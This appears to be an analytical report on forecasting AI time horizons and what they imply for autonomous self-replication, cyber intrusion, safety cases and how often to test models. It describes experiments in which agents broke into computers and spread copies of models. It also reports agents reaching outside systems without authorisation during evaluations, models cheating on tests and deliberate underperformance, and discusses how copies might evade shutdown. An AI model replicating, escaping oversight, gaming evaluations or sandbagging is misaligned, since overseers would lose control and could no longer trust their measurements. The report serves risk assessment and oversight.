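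Thresholds based on labour still require much more. Without people to split up the project, check the results and repair the failures, the agent has to do all of this itself and also choose the project. The models failed to design useful evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues, which suggests that the models still fall far short of this.

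## What task horizon would allow autonomous replication

An AI system that replicated on its own would have no researchers to split up its work or repair its failures, and people would be trying to find it and switch it off. METR's tasks have no opponents, so the task horizons measured on them are only indirect evidence about when replication becomes possible.

### The parts of autonomous replication

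The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks four abilities that replication requires. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, lists them as obtaining the model's files, obtaining computers, copying the model onto those computers and keeping access to them. Replication also requires money to pay for the computers. AISI's tests include passing the identity checks that banks and payment services run on new customers, and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

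How hard it is to get the files depends on the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download them. A private model would first have to get its own files past its company's security. A task horizon long enough for an open-weight model could therefore be far too short for a private one. But open-weight models are less capable. In 2026 AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that lag is between one and two doublings of the task horizon.

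Anthropic and Google DeepMind once set capability thresholds for replication, but both later dropped them. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. OpenAI's April 2025 framework treats replication as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the broader risk of loss of control, which is one of four systemic risks that developers must assess (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

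In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold with a checkpoint for further testing. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A checkpoint like this uses task length as a stand-in for the ability to replicate, but there are several reasons to think that no single length corresponds to that ability.

### Why a chain of stages calls for a longer horizon

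If the stages of replication are independent, their success rates multiply. An agent that succeeds at each of five stages 80% of the time completes all five 33% of the time. To complete all five half the time, it needs a success rate of 87% at each stage.

Suppose each of the five stages would take a skilled person eight hours, for a total of 40 hours, and an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, as GPT-6 Astra does. If the whole chain counts as one task, the agent succeeds half the time. If the stages count as five separate tasks, METR's formula with a slope β of 0.41 gives a success rate of 72% for each stage and 20% for the chain. In that case, the agent would need a horizon of about 200 hours to complete the chain half the time. Reaching that horizon would take 2.3 more doublings, or over eight months at METR's latest rate of progress.

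The two answers differ because success in METR's tests falls more slowly with task length than it would if long tasks were chains of independent short ones. One likely reason is that an agent in a test can go back and fix mistakes. It would have fewer chances to do this while replicating. If a cloud provider closes the agent's account, or a security team notices its first copy, the agent may lose everything it gained earlier. AISI points out that an AI system in the real world would have to complete the whole sequence without being detected.

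Staying in operation also has no natural length, because the work never ends. If defenders have a 10% chance of shutting an agent down each month, it has a 28% chance of lasting a year. The monthly chance of shutdown depends partly on how well the agent avoids mistakes and partly on how hard people look for it.

### Why many attempts call for a shorter one

An agent that rarely succeeds could still replicate if it, or many copies of it, tried often enough. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, 60 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

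By METR's formula, with the same slope as before, an agent succeeds 5% of the time at tasks about 145 times as long as its 50% horizon. A 5% chance at the 40-hour chain would therefore require a 50% horizon of 17 minutes, which the leading models passed by the end of 2024. The 17 minutes shouldn't be taken literally, since it comes from the far end of a fitted curve, as did the seven-second figure for the 99% horizon. But the required horizon for the same 40 hours of work ranges from 17 minutes to 200 hours, depending on how the forecaster treats stages and attempts. That range spans 9.5 doublings, or almost three years at METR's latest rate.

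Replication will eventually die out unless each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody shuts it down. If a copy has time for three attempts and each succeeds 20% of the time, it makes 0.6 new copies on average, so the number of copies shrinks. At a success rate of 40%, it makes 1.2, and the number grows. If defenders then found copies twice as fast, each copy would have time for only half as many attempts, and the average would fall back to 0.6.

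Whether an agent can keep replicating depends on the defenders as well as its own abilities. The same agent might spread through poorly maintained, unmonitored servers but die out in a well-monitored company network.

### Whether stages and attempts are independent

Copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots, so an obstacle that stops one copy may stop all of them. If 60 copies always succeeded or failed together, 60 attempts at 5% each would have a 5% chance of success, not the 95% they would have if they were independent. Correlation between the stages of a task helps the agent instead. If an agent that can do the hardest stage can always do the others, five stages at 80% each give an overall success rate of 80%, not 33%. Correlation therefore weakens both the argument that a chain of stages requires a much longer horizon and the argument that many copies make a much shorter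 one sufficient.

There is good evidence that an AI's repeated attempts at the same task are correlated. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted a METR task several times, it usually passed every time or failed every time. The pattern was even sharper in a late 2026 AISI test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro. More attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have added little.

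Those attempts were all at the same network, but replicating copies could try different ones. Suppose that 5% of networks have a weakness that an agent can always exploit and the rest have none. Sixty attempts at one randomly chosen network have a 5% chance of success, but attempts at 60 different networks have a 95% chance of at least one success. The correlation between copies therefore reduces the risk to a particular company much more than it reduces the risk that some network on the internet is breached.

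Attempts can also affect one another. A failed attempt may alert defenders, who then close the same weakness elsewhere, or it may give the agent information that helps the next copy. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and tests can't measure either effect if every attempt starts from the same state.

### What direct tests of replication have found

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests the parts of replication separately, using 20 evaluations. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of them over time, covering the four abilities that AISI tracks. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on these 11, but by the summer of 2025, two leading models exceeded 60%.

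That growth is roughly in line with METR's general trend. The longest task horizon doubled 5.9 times between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Under METR's formula, this would raise a score of 5% to 65% with a slope of 0.6, the average in the original paper, or to 37% with a slope of 0.41. The actual score falls within this wide range. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark of self-replication, cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable models completed more of the steps towards replication, which also suggests that general ability carries over to replication.

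A model with an average score above 60% could still replicate far less than 60% of the time, because replication requires all four abilities. If these were independent stages with a success rate of 60% each, the whole chain would succeed 13% of the time. Uneven rates lower this further. With rates of 90%, 90%, 30% and 30%, the average is still 60%, but the chain succeeds only 7% of the time. AISI found this kind of unevenness in the top five models of the third quarter of 2025, which were best at obtaining money and computers but struggled to copy a model onto new computers and keep access to them.

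AISI warns that its tasks simplify the real actions, and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting. At the end of 2025, it considered models unlikely to replicate under real conditions and had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to.

In 2026, Palisade Research, a security research group in Berkeley, tested more of the steps together. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes agents that broke into another computer, copied a model onto it and started it running. The new copy could then spread to other computers. In one run, an agent based on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, left copies in four countries. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

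This was much faster than METR's trend would suggest. At 3.6 months per doubling, the task horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year, which would raise a score of 6% to between 20% and 32%, using the same two slopes. The difference may be due to how narrow the test was. Scores on a benchmark that averages many different tasks rise gradually, as models master one task after another, but a model can go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at a single kind of task with a much smaller gain in general ability.

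Palisade's result also covers less than full replication. The researchers told the agents which computers to attack, and those computers had weak defences. Claude and GPT models can't access their own files, so they installed a Qwen model instead of themselves. The test therefore didn't include taking a private model's files from its developer, and the agents didn't need to earn money. In Palisade's simulation, a Claude Opus model made 13,000 copies in 12 hours, but the simulation assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit.

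The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who was not involved, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he argues that even a medium level of monitoring would make the outcome look far less alarming. He expects the copying to be noticed, because each new copy would send something like 100 gigabytes through a company's network. His objection is strongest for replication inside a monitored company and doesn't apply to a system that openly rents computers with money it has earned, since downloading large files to a rented machine is normal.

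The published evidence is limited. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control, covering models up to mid-2025. Only two of the studies covered replication, and their results conflicted, so the reviewers rated the evidence as "speculative". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The Palisade experiment tested newer models and fell outside the review's period.

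### Cyber skills as a check on the general trend

An AI system could obtain computers by breaking into them, and AISI has tracked this skill closely enough to compare it with METR's trend. AISI estimates cyber horizons by applying METR's method to a suite of self-contained security tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, human experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the other times. To keep results comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

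In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months since late 2024, for the 80% horizon. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period. The horizons were also similar in length, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes on AISI's tasks and GPT-5, released a month earlier, at 25 minutes on METR's, both at 80%. Up to that point, a forecaster could have used the general trend to predict cyber skills quite well.

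Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's estimates. If the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, it would have been about 45 minutes in April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more. METR's 80% horizon for the same model was three to four hours, which would imply a success rate below 80% on tasks of eight hours or more. AISI had too few long tasks to determine how much longer the model's cyber horizon was. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

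AISI also tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the steps were independent, a 60% overall success rate would require 98.4% success at each step, and 30% would require 96.3%. At 80% per step, a model would complete the attack less than once in a thousand attempts. Either the models had become extremely reliable at single steps, or they could recover from failed steps, and either ability would help with replication.

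The network was small and weakly defended, and the models started with access to it. AISI notes that its simulated networks at the time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. These networks therefore tested whether models could complete a long chain of steps, but not whether they could overcome the resistance that would make replication hard.

Zero Energy, the network that both Astra models broke into, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, three months after GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded. cursdeguvernare.ro reports that progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them during the year.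 AISI published the result in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It tested the models with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, so the test measures what the models can do, not what the public versions will do.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The range had automated protection running but no security team or AI to respond to an attack. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A fault in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

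GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 60 runs would cost about $10,000. An organised group could easily afford that, and an AI system might be able to earn it. At these prices, money is a weak obstacle to repeated attempts, and detection is a more important one.

Cyber skills give a system one way to obtain computers, which is only one part of replication. A system that can break into a computer may still be unable to copy its own files there or to keep running after somebody notices. A system that earns money and rents computers might not need to break into any. However, AISI's results show that a forecaster who relied on METR's general trend would have expected these cyber skills too late.

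### What the incidents of 2026 add

During 2026, AI agents under test at several organisations reached external systems without authorisation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's incident as one of several across the sector in which agents acted in ways their operators had not intended during evaluations. The incidents show that agents can act against real systems and that the barriers around a test can fail. They also provide some evidence about whether agents are inclined to act this way.

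But to show that it can replicate, an agent that reaches an outside system from its operator's computers would also have to get a copy of itself running elsewhere, pay for the copy or hide it, and keep it running while people searched for it.

### Testing the parts or extending the trend

Testing each step of replication separately shows which obstacle is holding models back. In 2025, AISI found that models were good at obtaining computers but poor at keeping access to them, which showed it where to look for the next improvement. It could not have learned this from a task horizon. A developer can also act on such a result, for example by making it harder to move model files out of the company.

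The tests can also mismeasure a model's ability. AISI reports finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes them look more dangerous than they are. Tight limits on computing power and deliberate underperformance make models look less dangerous, so these are the errors that could lead a developer to miss a real danger. AISI has shown that limits on computing power change both measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve. It also found that some models can deliberately underperform when asked, though by the end of 2025 it had not caught any doing so on their own.

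Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers may also be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly. A fully realistic test would let an AI system try to survive on the open internet. After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring, then resumed most of its evaluations around the beginning of October. A developer that depended on the paused tests would have had no new results during the pause.

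A trend line is easy to extend and can predict years ahead when AI agents will reach a given task horizon, whereas a test only covers existing models. But the horizon required for replication is so uncertain that the predicted date is of little use for deciding when to add safeguards. It is more useful for deciding when to start testing and how often to test.

Forecasters can also extrapolate scores from direct tests. The average RepliBench score rose from about 5% in early 2023 to about 60% in summer 2025. If it kept rising at the same rate in log odds, it would reach 90% around the autumn of 2026. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four 66% of the time. This forecast doesn't require choosing a dangerous horizon, but it still assumes that the past rate continues and that scores on simplified tasks carry over to the real world.

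Developers can use Palisade's figures to estimate how often to test. If the success rate rose steadily in log odds from 6% to 81%, tests every three months would have given 6%, 15%, 34%, 60% and 81%. A developer testing quarterly would have had some months to prepare after the first clear rise, while one testing yearly would have had none. Even quarterly tests could have missed the change on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successor three months later never failed. Counting how many steps of an attack each model completes, as AISI does on The Last Ones, could reveal progress before the first full success.

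## How such forecasts have been used and how they turned out

A developer that must choose safeguards for a model before finishing it can test its current model, project how much better the next ones could be, and argue that even the best of them will stay below a capability threshold. If the argument is sound, a release or a training run can go ahead without stronger safeguards. METR made this argument twice about OpenAI's models in 2025, for GPT-5 in August and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November.

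### The forecast as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system or a training run is acceptably safe. If it relies on a forecast, it needs a claim, evidence, a margin for error and an expiry date. The November report by METR can be set out this way:

| Part | What it covers | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which models stay below which threshold | OpenAI's models of the next six months are unlikely to make AI researchers over ten times as fast or to replicate on their own |
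| Evidence | Current horizon, past growth, checks for hidden ability | 50% horizon of 2 h 42 min, several years of growth data, assurances from OpenAI |
| Margin | Distance from the highest plausible horizon to a dangerous one | A ceiling of 20 hours, which METR judged too short for either danger |
| Expiry date | When somebody has to test again | Six months, or sooner after an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power |

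METR's claim about GPT-5 covered any further improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5, with no expiry date. That step had raised the 50% horizon from 1 hour 32 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, and another of the same proportion would have raised it to about 3 hours 24 minutes. But a developer would have had to test each new model to find out whether the claim covered it. METR acknowledged this circularity and, in November, used calendar time instead.

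Some of the evidence came from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two advances in the GPT-5 evaluation, a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and an AI monitor that read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. In November OpenAI stated that it had not suppressed the model's abilities, had not trained it to hide its reasoning, and had shared any tools known to improve its performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

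METR worked for two weeks under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to rely on the report as formal oversight.

### How METR arrived at 20 hours

METR resampled its data many times. For each sample, it estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the growth rate of OpenAI's models, then projected the horizon forward. It started each projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in internal use. For April 2026, the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which only one sample in 40 exceeded, was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other ways of projecting the trend would stay below 20 hours, so it took 20 hours as its ceiling.

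METR allowed for about seven months of growth by April, including the 60 days. By simple extrapolation, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would reach 5.4 hours in that time if it doubled every seven months, or 9.1 hours if it doubled every four. The ceiling was 3.7 times the first figure and 2.2 times the second.

Measurement error could take up most of that margin. METR's main estimate counted cheating as failure and included seven tasks that METR considered faulty. When METR removed those tasks and counted cheating as success, the horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. Even without further growth, that limit exceeded the April projection. METR still considered it far from a concerning level.

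METR judged the danger from agents at this ceiling by considering how reliably they would need to work. A researcher who spends 10% of the original working time checking and correcting an agent's code can become at most ten times as fast, even if the agent does everything else instantly. METR thought detailed review takes longer than that, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that need almost no supervision. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, which would still leave agents failing more than a fifth of day-long tasks. It also expected that an agent would need to be much more reliable to replicate while evading the police and fraud investigators.

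METR also argued that agents do better on benchmarks than in real work. In its trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. The leading models of the time had 50% horizons of about an hour. OpenAI's later data on its researchers' tasks support METR's general point. But the trial measured tools from early 2025, and METR used it to help judge models that would appear as late as May 2026. A safety case can therefore go out of date because its evidence about usefulness is old, even if its horizon estimate is new.

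### The ceiling and the models of spring 2026

The OpenAI models that METR measured in February 2026 had time horizons well below the April projection. GPT-5.2's was about half that of Claude Opus 4.6, and a commenter on tdko's posts noted that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored lower than GPT-5.2.

Anthropic's models came much closer to the projection. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, which was above the projection for April two months early, then corrected it to 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Malo and colleagues give METR's central estimate as 17.4 hours, which is outside the range METR considers reliable.

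It isn't clear whether Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours exceeded the projection, because METR replaced the TH1 task suite with TH1.1 after making the projection. The new suite gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 longer horizons. Raising the projection by the same amounts gives 15 to 21 hours, though the March correction might lower that by up to 20%. Mythos Preview was therefore close to a limit that METR calculated had only a 2.5% chance of being exceeded, although METR made that calculation for a different company.

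A claim about one company's AI does little to show that AI in general is safe, because a competitor may have more capable AI. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) described a plan to combine assessments of individual developers into regular assessments of the whole industry.

METR's conclusion about danger has held up better than the projection. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate, far short of the tenfold speed-up in the claim. Palisade Research's replication experiments used weakly defended computers, and people chose the targets. But the conclusion was easy to get right, because the thresholds were so far away that horizons could have grown twice as fast as METR expected without making it false. It also left out smaller speed-ups, which METR later criticised Anthropic for overlooking.

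By April 2026, the same argument would no longer have worked with the same ceiling. Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, doubled every four months over eight months (six for the forecast and two for internal use), would give a central projection of about 70 hours. That is more than three times the old ceiling and well above Rein's warning level of 40 hours.

The tests were also becoming too easy to measure the most capable agents. In November 2025, METR calculated that a composite agent matching the best agent on every task would score about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR had therefore not shown that its suite could measure a model at the 20-hour ceiling. By February, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), even TH1.1 was "nearly saturated".

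### Other dated forecasts

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecasts after GPT-5's release. He had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought 50% horizons to eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He now expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years and reach two work-weeks around the start of 2028. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

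In late 2025, 10 to 12 METR staff members answered an informal poll about the longest 50% horizon by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. The questions applied only if METR was still reporting a comparable measure, which the staff thought about 60% likely.

On 14 January 2026, before she joined METR, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She withdrew the forecast within weeks, after METR measured Opus 4.6. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she guessed that the horizon would exceed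 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still measurable.

The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

*AI 2027* can be scored on its curve for the end of 2025 and on a separate forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. According to tdko, the score was about 64% when the scenario appeared and about 75% after GPT-5, so it had risen about half as much as forecast. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agreed that progress was slower than in the scenario. He thought it reasonable to judge the project by its published curve, although the curve simplified the underlying model and GPT-5 did not strongly contradict that model's central path, which led to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

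Malo and colleagues fitted a trend only to leading models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025, then compared it with the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 80%: 4 h at the end of 2025 | About 30 min in November 2025, 3.1 h in April 2026 | Too high |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 50%: 11 h in September 2026, at his doubling time | About 40 h | Too low |
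| METR, November 2025 | 50%: at most 13 h 25 min in April 2026, for OpenAI | 17.4 h for Anthropic's best public model | Unclear for the industry |
| METR staff, late 2025 | 50%: 29% chance of over 32 h by the end of 2026 | About 40 h by September | Somewhat low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50%: 24 h at the end of 2026, range 15–40 h | About 40 h by September | Too low |
| Cotra, revised | 50%: over 100 h at the end of 2026 | About 40 h by September | Possibly too high |
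| Forecasting Research Institute | 80%: 3.4 h at the end of 2026 | 3.1 h by May | Probably too low |
| Malo and colleagues' check | 50%: trend from models before February 2025 | All eight later models above it, by a median factor of 3.6 | Too low |

The 40-hour outcome is Faisal's figure for GPT-6 Astra on TH2, so part of each forecast's error may come from the change of task suite. For example, Greenblatt's growth rate would give almost 18 hours instead of 11 if applied to GPT-5's longer horizon on TH1.1.

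The forecasts are also for the end of the year, so horizons could still grow after September. At one doubling every 3.6 months, Astra's horizon would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December, twice the top of Cotra's original range but below her revised guess. At the same rate, the 80% horizon would rise from 3.1 hours in April to about 16 hours, almost five times the panel's median.

### Which way the errors lean

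Most forecasts of the 2026 horizon were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a safety case, which needs a reliable upper limit. The forecasts that were too high had assumed a sharp rise over a short period, as *AI 2027* did for 2025.

These errors are not independent, however. Almost all of the low forecasts missed because horizons doubled faster than the long-run trend. The eight models above Malo and colleagues' line were also measured on the same task suite, and they counted as leading models because their measured horizons were long. Malo and colleagues caution that this selection and changes in the tasks may have affected the result. The record is good evidence that the older trend was too slow for 2025 and 2026, but weak evidence that forecasts will be too low in 2027.

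People who predicted a slowdown were no more accurate. One commenter on tdko's posts expected models to fall behind even the slower trend before they could do 8- to 16-hour tasks, but Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reached that range well ahead of the slower trend.

Forecasters also revised their views substantially in response to recent results. Greenblatt lowered his odds of early automation after GPT-5, then shifted back towards expecting faster progress after METR's study of Anthropic. Cotra more than quadrupled her central guess after one noisy measurement. She was right that her original median was too low, but her revised figure may prove no more accurate than the top of her original range.

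The stated ranges were too narrow. Astra reached the top of Cotra's 60% range with almost four months of the year left, and Mythos Preview came close to METR's 97.5% limit. Kwa and colleagues' interval for when AI agents would complete tasks that take a person a work-month also looks too late. Like many such intervals, it did not account for changes in the growth rate, which caused the largest errors here. The METR staff poll did better because respondents gave the high outcome a substantial probability.

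The same extrapolation can also be too low for METR's test tasks and too high for research tasks at 80% success. Naam grants that forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", but the forecast comes out too high in his comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google.

### Whether dangers are harder to forecast than horizons

Forecasts of the 50% horizon were usually off by a factor of two to four, which is one or two doublings, or four to seven months at the current rate. Forecasters made larger errors about how much AI would accelerate AI research. Greenblatt had expected AI to make research 15% to 30% faster in 2026. On METR's central estimates, AI made Anthropic's progress about 80% faster, roughly three to five times the gain he expected. AISI made a similar error about cyber ability in its prediction about Zero Energy.

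*AI 2027* shows that time horizons and the pace of AI research can depart from a forecast in opposite directions. AI agents reached the time horizon it forecast for the end of 2025 about four months late, but METR found that the pace of AI research had doubled at Anthropic before the scenario's date of early 2027. A forecaster who had used the time horizon to check whether the scenario was on schedule would have expected the doubling to come late as well.

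A horizon forecast extends a series that METR has already measured, while a forecast of danger also depends on an assumption about how horizons relate to danger. People can also disagree about whether the danger has arrived. METR, Anthropic and outside readers disagreed for months over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for acceleration. Horizon forecasts are easier to score, but only within the range that the tests can measure. A forecast for June 2026 could have been right or badly wrong depending on how METR counted cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

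Cotra suggests that very long horizons may be harder to interpret, because most software projects that take people months can be split into pieces of a few weeks each, which different people can do in parallel. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might make progress on projects of almost any size by dividing the work and keeping good records. She doubts this will fully work, because planning how to divide a six-month project might itself take two months. A colleague at METR suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. On that view, the horizon in solo hours could soon rise sharply without an equally large gain in ability, which would make forecasts in solo hours much less useful.

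In January, she had estimated a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again, because she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out. People still directed research at Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn, but one outcome can't show whether 10% was a good estimate.

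### Decisions before training

METR's trend relates horizons to release dates. A developer about to start a training run knows how much computing power the run will use and how its methods have changed, but the trend uses neither. It gives the same forecast for a cautious run as for one ten times larger than any before. METR's November report excluded breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power from its claim, though these are the cases that matter for many decisions about training.

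A measure taken from the training run itself might help. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to compare models by log-perplexity. This is the average of −log p over a text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next piece of text. A lower value means better predictions. Developers can measure it on the base model, before the training that teaches it to reason and use tools.

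OpenAI's published values show why perplexity alone isn't enough. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, have similar perplexity scores, but the 50% horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to about six hours, a factor of roughly 100. Almost all of that progress came from later stages of training, so a safety case that relied on perplexity would have missed it. Scores are also hard to compare because models differ in their data and in how they split text, and such a change might explain some of the apparent standstill. Scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Neither a horizon nor even a precise forecast of perplexity would show which dangerous abilities a model would have.

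Developers have better models than the ones they have released. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that improves on GPT-6.2, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was higher than the company's published figure because METR included unreleased models, as Infobae reports. METR's tracker covers only public models, so its trend shows when the public learns of an ability rather than when a company first has it.

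METR assumes that the best internal model is 60 days ahead of the best public one. At the current rate, horizons grow by about half a doubling in that time, so the internal model's horizon would be almost 1.5 times as long. With a four-month lead, it would be 2.2 times as long. Suppose a developer starts a four-month training run in January. With a two-month lead, the model finished in May would have the horizon that the public trend projects for July, six months after the decision to start the run. That horizon would be 3.2 times as long as that of the best public model in January.

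The lead of internal models over public ones can also change. If companies hold back their strongest models for safety reasons, the horizons of public models will grow more slowly while those of internal models continue to rise. A forecaster who saw only the public models could mistake the delay in release for slower progress.

### Margin and re-testing at 3.6 months per doubling

If m months pass between the start of one test and the moment when safeguards are ready after the next, and measurements can be too low by a factor e, the horizon that should trigger action is shorter than the dangerous one by a factor of

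e × 2^(m/D)

where D is the doubling time. With D at 3.6 months, horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, they would grow only 1.8-fold. To allow no more growth between tests than a six-month interval did at the older rate, a developer would have to test about every three months.

The whole delay is longer than the interval between tests. An outside evaluator that tests only public models might have to allow two months for the internal lead, half a month for testing and, as an assumption, three months for putting safeguards in place. With a measurement error of a factor of two, the trigger would have to be at these levels:

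| Months between tests | Total margin | Trigger if 40 h is dangerous | Trigger if a work-month is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 times | 5.7 h | 24 h |
| 3 | 10 times | 3.9 h | 16 h |
| 6 | 18 times | 2.2 h | 9 h |
| 12 | 58 times | 41 min | 2.9 h |

With tests every three months and a danger threshold of 40 hours, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed the trigger for action in November 2025, with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. With a threshold of one work-month, Mythos Preview would have reached the trigger in April 2026. With yearly tests and the 40-hour threshold, evaluators would have had to act on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, long before most people would have thought it necessary.

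A developer can reduce the margin by removing delays. If it tests its own models as soon as it has them and prepares its safeguards in advance, testing every three months leaves a delay of only three and a half months. The margin then falls from a factor of ten to about four, so if the danger begins at 40-hour tasks, the trigger rises to about ten hours. Testing monthly helps less, and it would be difficult to sustain because one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR.

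These margins are large enough only if growth doesn't speed up. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, an outside evaluator testing every three months would need a margin of 21 times instead of about 10. A safety case should therefore expire early if any new result shows faster growth. The margin is also useful only if the scale is reliable. If long tasks include another flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found, a single modest improvement could use up a tenfold margin.
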